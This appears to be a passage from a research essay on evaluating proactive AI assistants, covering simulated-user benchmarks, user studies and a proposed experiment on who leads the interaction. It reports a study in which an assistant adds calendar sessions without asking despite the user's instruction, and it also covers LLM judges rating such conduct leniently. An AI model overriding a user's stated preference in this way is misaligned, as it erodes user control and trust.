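| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 45.5%, 79.8% | 26.0%, 49.5% | 36.5%, 80.0% |
| GPT-5 | 37.0%, 70.7% | 25.0%, 34.7% | 36.5%, 77.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0%, 68.0% | 26.0%, 32.9% | 44.5%, 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.0%, 61.6% | 13.5%, 23.9% | 11.5%, 76.4% |

Claude was by far the strictest user. When it played both assistant and user, it accepted only 49.5% of its own proposals, whereas GPT-5-mini accepted 79.8% of them. Qwen accepted about three quarters of all proposals, including those from an assistant that then completed only 11.5% of the tasks.

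The assistants' ranking on success depends on which model plays the user, although Nathani and colleagues write that the relative order stays the same with all three users. Their claim is nearly true for acceptance, where only the bottom two places change. On success, Gemini 3 Flash comes third when GPT-5-mini is the user, ties for first when Claude is, and is clearly first when Qwen is. It trails the Claude assistant by 10.5 points with GPT-5-mini as the user and leads it by 8 with Qwen. Both gaps are about three times their standard error, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain them.

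They also report no sign that a model favours itself, because Claude has the highest acceptance rate whichever model plays the user. But this doesn't rule out a bias that increases Claude's lead. Claude leads GPT-5 by 14.8 points when Claude plays the user, 9.1 when GPT-5-mini does and 3.0 when Qwen does. Qwen also rises from last place to third when it judges its own proposals. These differences may be due to chance.

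If the interaction is a game, the ranking of assistants ought to depend on the user. In the meeting example, an assistant should make far fewer proposals to a careless user than to a careful one, so an assistant that suits one of them can easily be wrong for the other. Testing with a single simulator therefore shows only which assistant responds best to that simulator.

Nathani and colleagues prefer GPT-5-mini as the simulated user because its answers separate good assistants from bad ones. That makes the scores informative, but it isn't evidence that GPT-5-mini behaves like a person. To check that, researchers would have to test the same assistants on the same tasks with real people.

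Other researchers have tried to make simulated users more varied or more predictable. *ProactBench* (2026), a test of assistants in conversation, gives its simulated users 24 combinations of communication traits, and notes that PARE doesn't vary its user in this way. In *π-Bench* (2026), the simulator checks whether the assistant has already met any of the user's hidden requirements, then chooses what the user should reveal. Because these are separate steps, a developer can see whether a strange result came from the simulator's judgement or from what it said.

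### What real people do with offers of help

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had 65 students write programs for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with a proactive one. All the assistants used GPT-4o. The standard proactive version waited until the student had been idle for five seconds and left at least 20 seconds between rounds of suggestions. A second version could also preview its changes in the student's code. A third, persistent version left only five seconds between rounds and showed five suggestions at a time instead of three.

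| Proactive version | Gain in test cases passed over ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18% | 90% |
| With preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 11.6% | 47% |

The persistent version helped students about as much as the one with previews, but far fewer of them liked it, and some called it distracting or annoying. A test that measured only finished work, as PARE's success rate does, would not have shown this difference. The dislike would presumably matter more over months, when users can switch the assistant off.

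The gains are harder to interpret because the ordinary chat assistant couldn't see the student's code and the proactive ones could. Some of the benefit may come from seeing the code rather than from speaking first. One student said they preferred the proactive assistant because it had more context.

The study also casts doubt on acceptance as a measure. Students mostly used suggestions by opening, copying or previewing them, without pressing "accept" or "delete", and some found the buttons unnecessary. They pressed "accept" 69 times and "delete" 6 times, so an acceptance rate would be 92% but leave out most of their use. PARE's user has to accept a proposal to benefit from it, so its acceptance rate captures more of the use, but a developer who used the same measure in a real product could end up counting only a small part of what users do.

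Real people also want help at less regular times than a language model would guess. Tang and colleagues recorded 28,528 events in ordinary computer use, about a quarter of which involved an AI chatbot or similar tool. They measured how unevenly people's interactions were spread over time with a burstiness score:

B = (standard deviation of the gaps − average gap) / (standard deviation of the gaps + average gap)

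Purely random timing would score 0, and short bursts of activity with long silences between them would score near 1. People scored 0.787, while a language model deciding whether to interact at each of the same moments scored 0.166. These scores mean that the standard deviation of the gaps between interactions was over eight times the average gap for people, compared with 1.4 times for the model. A simulated user with such even timing could mislead an assistant about how long to stay silent.

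The data are real, but they show when people turned to an AI, which isn't quite the same as when they would have welcomed an offer of help. *Proactive Service Agents* makes this point and calls the moment of use a proxy for need. Someone may struggle for an hour without thinking to ask for help, or may ask a chatbot something they would hate to be interrupted about.

### Who controls the timing

*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters who starts the help when the help itself is the same. The 66 participants played Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players slide cars out of the way of a red one. One group had a help button. A second group set a timer before each puzzle, and help arrived whenever they had been inactive for that long. The third group had no help. Every puzzle began with a budget of $3, which fell by 1 cent per second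 and by 5 cents for each move the AI made, and participants received a bonus based on what was left.

The three groups got about equally far. People with the timer rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7 and people with the button at 4.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was statistically significant only when Luo and colleagues adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got. They ran 15 such adjusted comparisons between the two groups and four were significant, so this is weak evidence. Adjusting for the amount of help is also questionable, because having the button or the timer may affect how much help people use.

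The participants' pauses are more useful to a modeller. The pause before someone pressed the help button was typically longer than about 92% of their other pauses between moves on the same puzzle. This supports treating a pause as evidence that the user wants help, as in the example of users who wait for a proposal. However, pausing cost these participants money, so they were probably thinking, whereas a phone user who pauses may have put the phone down to do something else.

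The timer group also chose part of the assistant's policy before the puzzle started, which PARE's user cannot do. This is a simple way to give users more control without expecting them to work out the policy from experience.

### What one bad intervention does

Oh and colleagues asked 30 people to read logs of an assistant's behaviour over a simulated week and rate their trust in it from 1 to 5. In one log, a user learning a language tells the assistant to always ask before adding review sessions to the calendar. It asks on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session without asking, at a time when the user is free.

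When an assistant went from respecting such a preference to ignoring it, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points. The opposite change raised it by only 1.27. In a week where the assistant behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although the assistant's work was correct throughout. The participants were reading about somebody else's week, so people might react differently to their own assistant. Even so, the result suggests that a user's answer to a proposal depends partly on what the assistant did days earlier, which neither a recording nor a ten-turn run can capture.

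Language models judged the same kind of behaviour much more leniently. They gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.72 out of 5 for how understandable it was and 4.60 for competence, even though it often ignored the user's preference about when to ask. A simulated user built on a similar model may accept behaviour that a person wouldn't.

### An experiment on who leads

None of these studies tests whether users lead in the strict sense, by choosing a move with the assistant's response in mind. PARE always lets the user go first, and each run starts afresh, so the user can't learn an assistant's policy over several sessions. Oh and colleagues simulate several days, and their users' feedback can change later interactions. But they score the assistants and don't measure whether users learn to steer the assistants.

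Swapping the players in PARE's loop wouldn't test the order of moves very well, because they alternate anyway. The order makes a real difference only if the assistant gets one decision per email and must make it either before or after the user's first tap.

Researchers could run such an experiment with real people on a mock phone. For each invitation, they would give the participant a goal, which would be to schedule it in 75% of cases and to decline it in the rest. The assistant would not know the goal. Participants would be paid according to the payoff table. The researchers would record each person's habits in a first session without an assistant. Each participant would then use one of three assistants for ten sessions over several weeks.

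| Group | When the assistant decides | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Linked | after the first tap | proposes only if the user opened the calendar |
| Unlinked | after the first tap | proposes at random, about as often as in the linked group |
| Assistant first | before the first tap | always proposes |

If users lead, people in the linked group should gradually come to open the calendar for nearly every meeting they want and hardly any they don't. The other two groups shouldn't change this way, because their first tap has no effect on the assistant. The unlinked group controls for changes that come from practice or from getting proposals.

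With the habits from the calendar example, the linked group would start slightly below the group whose assistant moves first. It would overtake that group once people changed a little over a fifth of the taps where habit gives the wrong signal, a threshold that accounts for the effort of changing a habit. Real users' habits would differ, but researchers could calculate the threshold for them from the first session, before seeing any results.

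A change in people's taps would show that they adapt, but not that they think ahead, because they could learn to open the calendar by trial and error. To test whether they think ahead, the researchers could announce at the end that the assistant will now make a proposal when the user opens a reply, and no longer when they open the calendar. People who choose their tap by predicting the assistant's response should switch on the next email, while those who are repeating what has worked will keep opening the calendar for a while.

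If first taps changed no more in the linked group than in the unlinked one, the result would be evidence against the Stackelberg model, at least for tasks like these. Users would be moving first without taking the assistant's response into account, and a single-agent POMDP would suffice. Ten sessions should be enough to test this, because Chasnov and colleagues' participants discovered how a machine responded within minutes, although they had an on-screen bar to guide them.

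A cheaper version with simulated users could help find flaws in the design, as long as the simulator kept a memory of earlier sessions. It couldn't settle the question, because PARE's results changed a lot depending on which model played the user.

Even a clear result in favour of signalling would fit an assistance game as well as a Stackelberg game, because the user and the assistant have the same goal in all three groups. To tell the models apart, we need a conflict, such as the earlier example of an assistant that favours long meetings, where the user wants 30 minutes and the default is 10. Suppose the assistant offers 45 minutes, but after one refusal it offers 30 from then on. By refusing, the user loses the equivalent of 5 minutes once and gains the equivalent of 15 at every later meeting.

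A user who leads should therefore refuse the first offer, even though accepting it would be better that day. If people who know the rule refuse, this supports the model with the user as leader over a model of short-sighted users, which predicts that they will accept. If they accept 45 minutes week after week, a better model has the developer as leader, choosing the opening offer because users will accept it.
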